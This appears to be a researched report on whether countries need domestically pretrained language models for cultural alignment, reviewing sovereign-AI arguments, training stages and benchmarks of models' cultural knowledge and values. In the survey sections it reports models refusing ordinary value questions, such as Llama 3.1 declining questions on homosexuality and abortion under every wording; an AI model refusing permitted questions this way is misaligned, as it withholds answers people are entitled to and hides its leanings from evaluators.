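# Whether Culturally Aligned AI Behavior Requires Domestic Pretraining

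## The claim that a country needs its own pretrained model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, an ability it learns from a very large body of existing writing. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and people elsewhere use them to look things up, draft letters and do homework. Many governments have responded by pursuing "sovereign AI", a loose term for national control over the data, computers and models a country relies on. Part of the case for it is cultural. Proponents argue that a model trained abroad gives answers that reflect foreign values, and that a country wanting a model with its own values has to train one from scratch on text it chooses.

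One statement of this view is the Bangkok Declaration, which delegates adopted in February 2026 at a summit of the AI for Developing Countries Forum (AIFOD). David Lam, in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* (2026), reports that over 100 countries attended and that, under the key clause, a nation must own the creation of models if they are to reflect its "languages, cultures, and values". The declaration shows that the idea has spread widely, but it probably commits no government to anything. Although the summit met in a United Nations building, AIFOD was founded in 2023 by lawyers, technology enthusiasts, humanitarian workers and academics, according to its *The Inspiring Journey of the AI for Developing Countries Forum*. An earlier text, AIFOD's *AI For Developing Countries Vienna Forum Outcome Declaration* (2024), was made on behalf of "participants"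 from government, business and civil society rather than states.

A 2026 column in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah makes a fuller argument. It describes "epistemic dependency", in which a society gets its knowledge through models trained elsewhere, on texts it did not select and under values it did not choose. The columnist writes that this is harder to see than energy dependency, because the developer decides at the design stage which sources a model treats as authoritative and which questions it declines. On this account, the deepest harm happens during training, before anyone uses the model, and any defect passes into every application built on it. If that is right, later correction comes too late and only an indigenous model will do. The column presents Bilge, a family of models from the state research body TÜBİTAK BILGEM, as Turkey's answer. Bilge has versions with 1.9 billion and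 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and a version with 122 billion is in development. However, the column gives no measurement of any model's values, and the only performance result it reports for Bilge concerns translation.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, is the idea's most vocal promoter and has pushed it since at least 2023. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history" (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog). At Davos in January 2026 he described language and culture as a country's "fundamental natural resource" (LatestLY, *Jensen Huang on AI*). *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of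 the concept, and cites reports that sovereign AI accounts for roughly $30 billion, or 14%, of its revenue. In October 2026 Huang toured Europe to promote sovereign AI, alongside about $10 billion of Nvidia investment there (Basu, 2026, *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI*).

Nvidia's commercial interest does not make the claim false, but its products do not require a country to pretrain its own model. It sells chips regardless of what a country runs on them, and it promotes Nemotron, a family of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), as material for systems that reflect local languages and cultures. A country that builds on Nemotron is adapting an American model. Huang's practical advice is also milder than the slogan. In September 2026, according to IANS's *Countries must build their own AI capacity*,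 he told governments to use off-the-shelf AI "wherever you can" and to build as much as they need.

Sceptics mostly object to the cost. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, says a competitive model costs billions of dollars and expects the benefits of South Korea's contest among five domestic developers to be largely symbolic. The founder of Egune AI, a Mongolian company, told her that its first model, from 2023, wrote Mongolian poetry very well, "but its general knowledge was almost zero". A later, much larger model did better but had only about 20,000 daily users. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* treats the idea as a way to sell chips, and quotes Huang's assurance in Dubai that codifying a nation's language and culture is "not that costly".

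Thorbecke argues that governments should run foreign models on domestic machines, because it then matters less where the models were trained. This answers the worry about control but not the worry about culture, since an unmodified model has the same dispositions wherever it runs.

People who share the cultural aim do not all agree that it requires a model built from scratch. At the Bangkok summit, Sebastian Werner of Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommended specialised models built on open-source foundations, The American Bazaar reported. Similarly, the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, called for open-source AI as the way to accommodate cultural and linguistic diversity while preserving sovereignty in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

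### Three steps that evidence can test

The cultural argument breaks into three steps:

1. Foreign models carry foreign values.
2. Those values come from the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns to predict.
3. Only domestic pretraining, meaning training from scratch under a country's own control on a corpus it has chosen, can replace them.

Researchers can test the first step by asking models and people in many countries the same questions about values. They can test the second by tracking a model's answers through the stages of its training, or by changing only the pretraining text. Testing the third requires comparing a domestically pretrained model with an adapted foreign model on equal terms.

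Even if the first two steps are true, the third does not follow. Developers continue training a model after pretraining, and this later training changes its behavior a good deal. For example, a model that would have continued almost any text learns to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Later training might therefore also remove a disposition that came from pretraining.

The third step requires a further premise, that later training cannot override the effects of pretraining. This could be true for either of two reasons. Later training might be shallow, so that a model gives the local answer to questions resembling its training examples but returns to the old answer when a question is unfamiliar or in another language. Or the model might lack the material, since training it in tone won't let it describe a festival it has read nothing about. Missing material matters more for cultural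 knowledge (facts about a society) than for cultural values (judgments about what is good or permissible), and the evidence on the two differs. The premise is empirical, and the Turkish column asserts it without testing it.

The second step could also fail. If a model's values come mainly from the later stages of training, a country could pretrain a model on its own corpus, fine-tune it on example answers copied from an American assistant, and end up with the values that domestic pretraining was meant to keep out.

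A weaker claim is that domestic pretraining gives a closer cultural fit than adaptation does, but isn't the only way to achieve cultural alignment. Writing about the regional model Latam-GPT in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, Levy Daniel (2026) allows that full autonomy "might be safer and more culturally aligned" but calls it extremely costly. On this weaker claim, the case for domestic pretraining depends on how much closer the fit is and what else the money could buy.

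### How developers make an assistant

The stages are easier to follow with an example from Thorbecke's column in the Taipei Times, in which ChatGPT writes "Sea of Japan" where the South Korean government prefers "East Sea". Someone who wanted to change that could intervene at five points.

**Pretraining** comes first and costs the most. The developer gathers an enormous corpus of web pages, books and other documents, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum does not measure whether the text is true or morally right. If "Sea of Japan" is the more common name in a given kind of sentence, the model will tend to give it the higher probability there. The result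 is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

A country that controls this stage chooses which languages and archives go into the corpus, in what proportions, and what stays out, but the supply of text limits that choice. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) lists a lack of Arabic training data among Qatar's difficulties, and a developer short of local text will be tempted to make up the volume with English, which reintroduces foreign material. A country can also skip the first and largest run and use continued pretraining, which applies the same procedure to someone else's base model using local text.

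**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) comes next. People, or another model, write example requests with the answers the developer wants, and the model trains on these pairs until it answers the same way. The set of examples is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. A Korean team could include questions about the sea with "East Sea" in the answers. It could also commission answers about marriage or what grown children owe their parents, and choose who writes them.

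**Preference optimization** works on pairs of answers to one request, of which a judge has marked the better. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a score r to these judgments, so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model then trains to produce answers with high scores, less a penalty for moving away from the model that SFT produced:

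average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

β sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the model fluent and stops it from exploiting flaws in the score. The penalty is also designed to limit how far this stage can move the model from its starting point, which is one reason to take seriously the idea that pretrained values persist. A country can choose the judges at this stage and write the rules they use.

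SFT and preference optimization make up most of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue that cultural assumptions can enter during both pretraining and preference learning. The raw corpus contains them before anyone has made a choice about values, and in preference learning the model picks up judgments of what is "safe" or "appropriate". The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure which stage has more influence, but the second and third steps of the argument for domestic pretraining depend on the answer.

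The two remaining points change a finished model's input but not its parameters. A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. One sentence telling it to write "East Sea" would probably resolve the Korean complaint quickly. It is much less clear whether a sentence about filial duty or free speech would work as well. With **retrieval**, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The country decides what the collection contains, such as statutes, school textbooks or its mapping agency's naming rules.

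Developers can use a written specification of how the model should behave at different points in this order. They can give it to the people who write SFT answers as guidance, give it to the judges as instructions, or use it as the system prompt.

### From domestic pretraining to a foreign model as it is

The table lists the options at these points of intervention, from the most domestic control over how the model is made to the least. A country can combine several of them.

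| Option | Starting point | What the country supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic pretraining | No existing model | The whole corpus, the computing power and the post-training |
| Continued pretraining | A foreign open-weight model | A large body of local text, usually with post-training as well |
| Post-training only | A foreign open-weight model | Example answers and preference judgments |
| Retrieval | A finished foreign assistant | A searchable collection of local documents |
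| System prompt | A finished foreign assistant | Written instructions |
| Use as it is | A finished foreign assistant | Nothing |

Southeast Asia has a model in each of the top two rows. Malaysia's ILMU, from the conglomerate YTL Corporation and Universiti Malaya, is the region's only model trained from scratch, according to Lam's article in Fulcrum. Singapore's SEA-LION developers take existing models such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, train them further on data from 13 regional languages and then fine-tune them. Lam counts both as sovereign models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI also build on foreign models.

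Political vocabulary blurs the difference between the rows. Lam writes that SEA-LION "pre-trains" existing models, and Tarre (2026) reports in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* that Nvidia's recommended national strategy includes training models with local data, a phrase that fits any of the top three rows. A government can therefore say truthfully that its model learned from national data even if the model was first trained in California or Hangzhou. On a strict reading of the third step, such a model cannot deliver the cultural fit that the Bangkok Declaration calls for. One drawback of adaptation is that the publisher of an open-weight model may keep its training data private, as Lam notes of Llama, so the adapting team cannot inspect the text that shaped the model.

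### Reasons that do not depend on culture

A government may want a national model for reasons unrelated to where a model's values come from, the most pressing being control over supply. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and that the company shut both down worldwide. Earlier that year, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had banned xAI's model Grok after people used it to generate sexualised images of women and children without consent. Lam takes the Grok episode as a warning about dependence. It also showed that the three governments had some leverage, since xAI restricted the feature and they then lifted their bans.

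Security is a related reason. Thoughtworks describes a British project, Lumen Sovereign, whose partners include banks and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. One of the project's attractions is that it can run in a data centre cut off from outside networks. Jobs are another reason. Qatar's partnership with the American company Scale AI covers research on Arabic language and culture, as well as training and career mentoring for Qatari students and graduates.

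The argument about language coverage is the closest to the cultural argument, and the two are easy to confuse. Noor and Kanitroj (2025), in *Western Bias in AI*, point out that people in Southeast Asia speak over 1,200 languages, while many models learn mainly from English text and Western perspectives. Egune's founder started his company because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian poorly and, he said, "our market is too small" for anyone else to help. Speakers need a model that can write their language properly, whatever its values are, but even one that writes it perfectly may still give moral advice that they find foreign.

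## How cultural knowledge and cultural values are measured

Testers can score a language model's cultural knowledge against an answer key, but cultural values have no key, so testers can only check whose answers the model's answers resemble. A model can be right about one culture's customs and still give advice that reflects another culture's values. For example, it may correctly state that many people in India avoid eating with the left hand. If a mother in Pune then asks whether she should correct her left-handed son at dinner, the same model might tell her to let him use whichever hand he likes, as an American parenting column probably would.

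Cultural practices fall between knowledge and values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested models built for India and divided culture into values (what people believe) and practices (what they do). Some practice tests only require a model to recall a custom. Others require it to apply the custom to a scene, such as working out whether a dinner guest in Delhi is being rude. A model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

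These failures may need different remedies. Local text can supply a missing fact, but it won't necessarily help a model that already has the facts but applies another society's standard. Such a model may need example answers, preference judgments or written instructions that show which standard to use. A score that mixes the two failures could lead a government to pay for a national corpus when the problem was in post-training, or the reverse.

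### Tests of knowledge and practice

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) consists of questions about customs that contributors knew first-hand. A contributor described a custom, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues, and an AI helper turned it into a question with four options. The contributor then tried the question on a model and revised it to make it harder. Five people from the relevant country or region checked each question, and the team kept those on which at least four agreed on an answer. That left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 countries and regions.

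In the benchmark's easy version, a model picks one of four options, so guessing scores 25%. In the hard version, it marks each option true or false separately and earns the point only if all four marks are right, so guessing scores 6.25%. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, dropped from 89.6% on the easy version to about 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4%. Word association explains part of the easy score, since Chiu and colleagues got 40% by picking the option closest in meaning to the country's name, without using the question. On the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer but only 20.9% on questions with several. For example, a model might accept chopsticks as an everyday utensil in China but wrongly reject spoons.

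NormAd tests whether a model can apply a custom. In one item from Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's house, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable: yes, no or neutral. The story never names a country. The model gets the context separately, at one of three levels:

- the country alone ("India")
- the country and a general value ("hygiene in dining")
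- the rule itself ("avoid eating with your left hand")

Comparing a model's answers across the levels helps show why it fails. A model that answers wrongly when given only the country, but correctly when given the rule, probably lacks the fact or fails to recall it. A model that still answers wrongly when given the rule can't apply what it reads. The best models of 2024 scored under 60% with only the country and the value, and under 82% with the rule, compared with 95.6% for people. Supplying the local rule, as retrieval would, therefore raised scores considerably but still left almost one item in five wrong.

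NormAd's 2,633 stories cover 75 countries, but they depend on one source, the Cultural Atlas, which Australian organisations created to teach Australians about other cultures. The Atlas draws on interviews with community members. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from the Atlas's etiquette pages. Online workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of the stories against the Atlas, so they probably would not have caught errors in the Atlas itself.

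The number of questions on any one country is also small. Agarwal and colleagues used 46 Indian questions from CulturalBench and 29 from NormAd. They asked a model each CulturalBench question 120 times, using every order of the options, which cancels out any preference for option A. But the repetition doesn't add questions, so each of the 46 is still worth about two percentage points.

*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of practice that covers stereotypes. It gave models short statements that people somewhere recognise as stereotypes, and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise them. The models answered yes far too often. With English prompts and an American context, GPT-5.2 ruled out only 13% of the statements that Americans would not recognise as stereotypes. It may have lacked the facts about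 Americans, or it may have had them and ignored the context. The test has no equivalent of NormAd's third level to tell these apart.

### Tests of values

Researchers usually measure human values with the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of interviews conducted in many countries since 1981 about religion, family, politics and trust. Interviewers record most answers as numbers. For example, respondents rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of the survey's measures to a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise God, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, trust and political participation.

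To draw the map, researchers average each country's answers and apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers on which countries differ most. A country's coordinates are its rescaled scores on the first two combinations. Researchers place a model on the map by applying the same formula to its answers to the same ten questions. Agarwal and colleagues asked each question 100 times, using ten wordings of an instruction to answer as an average person, and averaged the results. They used the distance between India and the United States as a benchmark. Under ordinary prompting, every Indian model they tested was farther from India than the United States is, which means that an average American would represent Indian values better than any of these models.

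The map compares averages on ten broad questions. GlobalOpinionQA compares whole distributions of answers on many concrete ones. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled it from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the WVS. For each question they set the share of a country's respondents who chose each option beside the probability that the model gives it. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

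distance(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The sums run over the answer options. The distance is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they have no answer in common.

In an invented yes-or-no question, 70% of Indians and 30% of Americans answer yes, while a model gives yes a probability of 40%. The model's similarity is about 0.74 to India and 0.91 to the United States. Agarwal and colleagues subtract the American similarity from the Indian one to get a raw tilt, here −0.17, where negative values mean the model leans toward the United States. The size of this tilt should be judged against the distance between the two countries, which is about 0.34 on this question. That distance is also the largest possible tilt, because a model's distance from India cannot exceed its distance from the United States plus the distance between the two countries. Dividing −0.17 by 0.34 gives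 a normalized tilt of about −0.49, or about halfway from neutral to the American position. The table includes two other models for comparison.

| Model's answers (yes/no) | Similarity to India | Similarity to US | Raw tilt | Normalized tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 40/60 | 0.74 | 0.91 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| 0/100 | 0.30 | 0.59 | −0.29 | −0.84 |

The model in the last row always gives the American majority's answer, yet it resembles the American public less (0.59) than the Indian public does (0.66), because it puts all its probability on one answer where Americans are divided. Real models do this too. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans chose it. A tilt of zero could come from a model halfway between two countries or from one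 equally remote from both, so tilt needs to be read alongside the similarities.

Agarwal and colleagues used only the 94 questions on which the similarity between India and the United States was 0.6 or less, which would have excluded the invented question. When two publics almost agree, calculating a tilt score means dividing by a number close to zero, which magnifies any noise. Their tilt scores therefore leave out the many issues on which the two countries agree.

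### What a correct average can hide

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, defines dispersion retention as the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of a model's simulated answers divided by that of real people's answers. A value of 1 means the spreads match, and a value above 1 means the simulated people disagree more than the real ones. A model can match the average answer and still understate disagreement. Suppose half the people in a country answer 3 on a ten-point question and half answer 9, while a model simulating them answers 5 half the time and 7 the other half. Both averages are 6, but the standard deviation is 3 for the people and 1 for the model, so the model retains a third of the spread.

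Ziaei gave models descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents, about 60 words each, and had them predict each person's answers. The most accurate model was right 57.9% of the time and retained half the human spread overall, but only 11% for Nigeria. Giving everyone in a country its most common answer to each question would have been right 63.2% of the time, with no variation within any country. A model can therefore score well on accuracy while erasing the differences between people. Retained spread is not enough on its own either, because a model can have the right spread around the wrong average.

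People's answers to different survey questions are also related. For instance, people who want a larger public role for religion may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared these links between answers in models and in people. Of the setups he tested, a Mistral model that reasoned before answering came closest to American averages, but the links between its answers were much too rigid. On his measure of distance, its pattern of links was 1.62 from the American pattern, while those of the human populations he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 from one another.

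*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, a 2025 comparison, found that models portrayed different countries similarly, placing them near the middle of most scales. A model will therefore seem well aligned with a country whose people answer near the middle, even though it barely distinguishes that country from others. To account for this, the paper scores closeness to the survey data relative to the pull toward a global average.

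### Objections to the measurements

Critics point out that a model's answers change even when the substance of the question doesn't. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts for six tests in seven ways and recorded how often a model gave its most common answer. The rate was 84.9% on questions with a right answer, including CulturalBench, and 78.7% on questions about values and opinions, including the WVS. Near-synonyms made little difference to either group, but changing the order of the options cut the rates to 48.5% and 32.8%. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from the order of the options, which testers can deal with by averaging results across every order.

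The effects of other choices are harder to average out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the direction of answer scales and switched replies between numbers and words, which often shifted results by more than the typical difference between countries. They also found that a model's agreement with a culture on a few dimensions was a poor guide to its agreement on others, which is a reason for caution about any map built on ten questions. Libovický could make the Mistral model look very American or very foreign by changing how it selected its words. Its average squared difference from American answers was 0.022 when it sampled among likely words and 0.188 when it always took the most likely word. By comparison, the difference between Germany and Iran is only 0.069.

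Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied this criticism to the cultural map. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the combined variation in a model's answers across repeated runs and rewordings exceeded the spread between different models' average answers. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 map units, which is as large as the distance between some countries. Even so, all ten models that they could place, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map under neutral instructions.

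The signal in their ratio is the difference between models, so the ratio would be high if every model gave nearly the same American answer, even though all of them would be far from India. A high ratio means that the question can't separate one model from another, but the question may still separate the models from a country.

Comparisons between models may also be more reliable than the scores themselves. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on scenarios with two defensible options, varying the topic and the role the model played. For eleven of the models, it also varied the language and the randomness of the output. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. On that evidence, a finding that, under identical prompts, a regional model is closer to India than its base model is deserves more trust than either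 model's coordinates. However, only three of the fourteen earlier instruments the paper reviewed came with reliability statistics of this kind.

Wording also affects how people answer. *LKValues* (2026) asked Sri Lankans how important "political freedom" was, and many chose "not very important" options, but respondents endorsed the idea more strongly when it appeared in a concrete scenario. The paper concludes that the term was unfamiliar. A model's answers can therefore differ from survey results because the question was poor, not only because the model is foreign.

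Another worry is that users rarely give an assistant a multiple-choice questionnaire, and direct questions can also produce evasive answers. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) found that a Llama model refused 10% to 30% of direct questions, depending on the prompt, and that 40% of a Qwen model's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. They rewrote the questions as dilemmas. For example, instead of rating the importance of religion, the model decides whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. To check that the dilemmas measured the same values, they gave both versions to 65 people in Vietnam, whose answers to the two were significantly related on six of the ten topics. Scenario decisions may also depend less on wording. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed questionnaire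 scores by 9.3% and scenario decisions by 2.5%.

But a dilemma with two options is still a forced choice. Khan and colleagues found that an earlier study's conclusions about models' preferences did not hold up once indifference was an allowed answer. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which the same model's questionnaire and free-text answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), and another in which stated values only weakly predicted behavior in a donation task. They also cite work that found models fairly consistent between the two formats. The question is unresolved, so for now a survey score is weak evidence of what a model will advise.

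The best reply is to test ordinary use directly. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians write short texts, most of them with a model's suggestions. Such tests can be unstable too, but a conclusion may still hold. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering the options changed the choices of all six models tested, but that no order made them choose as people did.

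The last objection is that a national average hides differences of opinion within a country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented example, the 30% of Indians who answered no would number over 400 million, more than the population of the United States, and a model that always sided with the Indian majority would never give their answer. Which of these groups a national model should match is a political question. Comparing distributions at least shows that a minority exists. Researchers can also score a model against each region or religion separately, but the sample is often too small. The WVS interviewed about 1,500 people in Iran, so a group that makes up 2% of the country would supply around 30 of them. Knowledge tests leave out minorities for a different reason. CulturalBench has a dependable answer key partly because it drops questions on which people from the same country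 disagree, and these probably include questions about customs that vary by region or religion.

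## Surveys put to deployed models

Surveys test the first step of the cultural argument, that foreign models carry foreign values. When the prompt names no country, the answers show the model's default values, which have leaned toward those of rich Western countries since the first studies. When the prompt tells the model to answer as, for example, an average Jordanian, the answers mostly show its knowledge of Jordanian opinion. Answers on behalf of a named country have improved a good deal, though not for every population.

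### The first audits

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues put the questions in GlobalOpinionQA to one model, an assistant made by their company, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not change this. Asked in Russian, for example, the model still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians.

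Asking how someone from a particular country would respond had more effect. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers came to resemble that country's more than any other's, but some were caricatures. For example, about 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to respond as a Russian. With the Russian prompt, it gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose.

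In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked language models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The final version, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024, covers five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They told each model, in English, to answer as an average human being, varying the wording ten times for all but the oldest model. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories.

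GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 3.95 from Ghana, 4.00 from Libya and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values to a similar degree. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the other two were near the world average.

Tao and colleagues then changed the instruction so that the model answered as someone born and living in a given country. The table shows the average distance between the model and the countries before and after the change, and the share of countries for which the match improved.

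| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column counts any improvement, however small, so it's a poor guide to how well the instruction worked. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

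The effect also varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, so on this measure a Jordanian national model could do only slightly better than GPT-4o with one added sentence. Naming Finland raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, and naming Taiwan raised it from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finnish ones, and its answers as an average Finn were much less accurate. Later tests of such prompts use more questions, such as the 101 that *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts to newer models.

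### The Western tilt in 2026

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the default test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Every model they could place on the map fell in the self-expression half, and the models' average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. However, almost all of the twelve came out in 2024 or earlier, so the result is stronger evidence that the tilt extends across developers than that it has persisted over time.

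Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the group, may show some change. It scored 1.28 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o and about 0.4 for the average country. But Sonnet's position is not very stable. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions changed its original answer. GPT-4o and three other models always gave the most permissive answer, 10 out of 10.

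Some models' cultural leanings have also become hard to measure. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so a refusal can hide a model's leaning without removing it.

Giving a model a role in the prompt shifts its answers but leaves most of them near the default. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) had five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, answer the ten questions as people in 234 occupations. Most answers stayed on the self-expression side, near Protestant Europe. Answers given as auditors and cybersecurity analysts were more secular and closer to the group of countries that the map labels Confucian, while those given as police and military officers moved toward the centre.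 Pastors' answers moved toward Latin America. Hardly any occupation came close to the centre of the African-Islamic group or of West and South Asia.

Eren and colleagues did not compare these answers with surveys of real auditors or pastors, so they can't say whether the differences between occupations are accurate. They also used ChatGPT to draw up the list of occupations. Still, the result matters in practice because developers often give an assistant a job in its system prompt ("you are a helpful accountant") without mentioning a country. On this evidence, an accounting assistant in Amman would start from values much closer to those of people in Stockholm than to those of its users.

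The most recent audit, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 named countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. For each of the ten map questions, the models estimated what share of a country's population would choose each option. The researchers repeated every query ten times and averaged the results.

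When the prompt named a country but no year, the models generally placed the country close to its latest surveyed position. This appears to be a marked improvement on GPT-4o, which was still 1.57 units off on average, although the two studies scale the map differently, so their distances can't be compared directly. The survey's results and the map are also published, so they may have been in the models' training data.

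The remaining errors concern change over time. The models' descriptions tended to lag several years behind the latest survey. When Daryani and colleagues also named the year of each survey, the models reproduced only part of the actual change, and showed change in countries where little had occurred. They rarely reproduced a reversal, in which a society moves one way and then turns back. The evidence on reversals is thin, because only seven of the 40 countries were candidates and the survey data left the paths of another nineteen unclear.

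This kind of lag could come from training text that built up over decades. If so, a national corpus heavy with archives and classic literature might make the lag worse, and a country that pretrained its own model to avoid American values could end up with one that reflects the values of its own earlier generations.

Models still tilt in the same direction when a prompt names no country, though the tilt may be weaker in some newer models. If the prompt names a country, the best models now roughly match that country's average, but their answers are somewhat out of date.

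### Whom the models represent worst

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, used 160 WVS questions in 59 countries. They grouped each country's respondents by two traits at a time, such as women aged 18 to 24, which gave 2,420 groups. They described each group to nine open-weight models and compared the probabilities each model gave the answer options with the group's actual answers. The accuracy score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used, so the same mismatch lowers the score less here than on GlobalOpinionQA.

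The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739. Accuracy was highest for populations in Australia, North America and Europe, and lowest for those in the Middle East, including Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. It generally rose with a country's GDP per capita, internet use and quality of government.

The differences between countries are systematic but, on average, not large. For the most accurate model, the Chinese GLM-4-9B, the standard deviation between countries was about 0.036, while the best and worst models were 0.2 apart. Sampling noise may also explain a little of the pattern. The survey had about 1,200 respondents in each of the three lowest-scoring countries named above and 4,018 in Canada, and some groups had as few as 11 people.

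The failures can be much worse on single questions. Given a choice between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians choose security and 70% of Americans choose freedom. When Jian and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B in English to answer as Jordanians, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. When they prompted it in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2%. The prompt language made a large difference here, unlike in the 2023 study, but Arabic prompts lowered accuracy for some other models.

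Jian and colleagues interpret the errors as a pull toward American answers, and on more than half the questions GLM-4-9B's simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis. One of their examples suggests a different explanation. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, but the model put both at around 40%. That is below both real figures, and closer to the American one only because Americans are less unanimous. A model that spreads its answers too evenly will seem American when compared with any population whose members largely agree. This can't explain the Jordanian example, where the model's answers were more concentrated than those of Americans.

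In another test, Jian and colleagues added the same group's real answers to three related questions to the prompt. Accuracy rose for nearly every model, and the variation in GLM-4-9B's accuracy between countries, relative to its average, fell by almost half. At least some of the inequality therefore comes from missing information that a prompt can supply if someone has surveyed the population.

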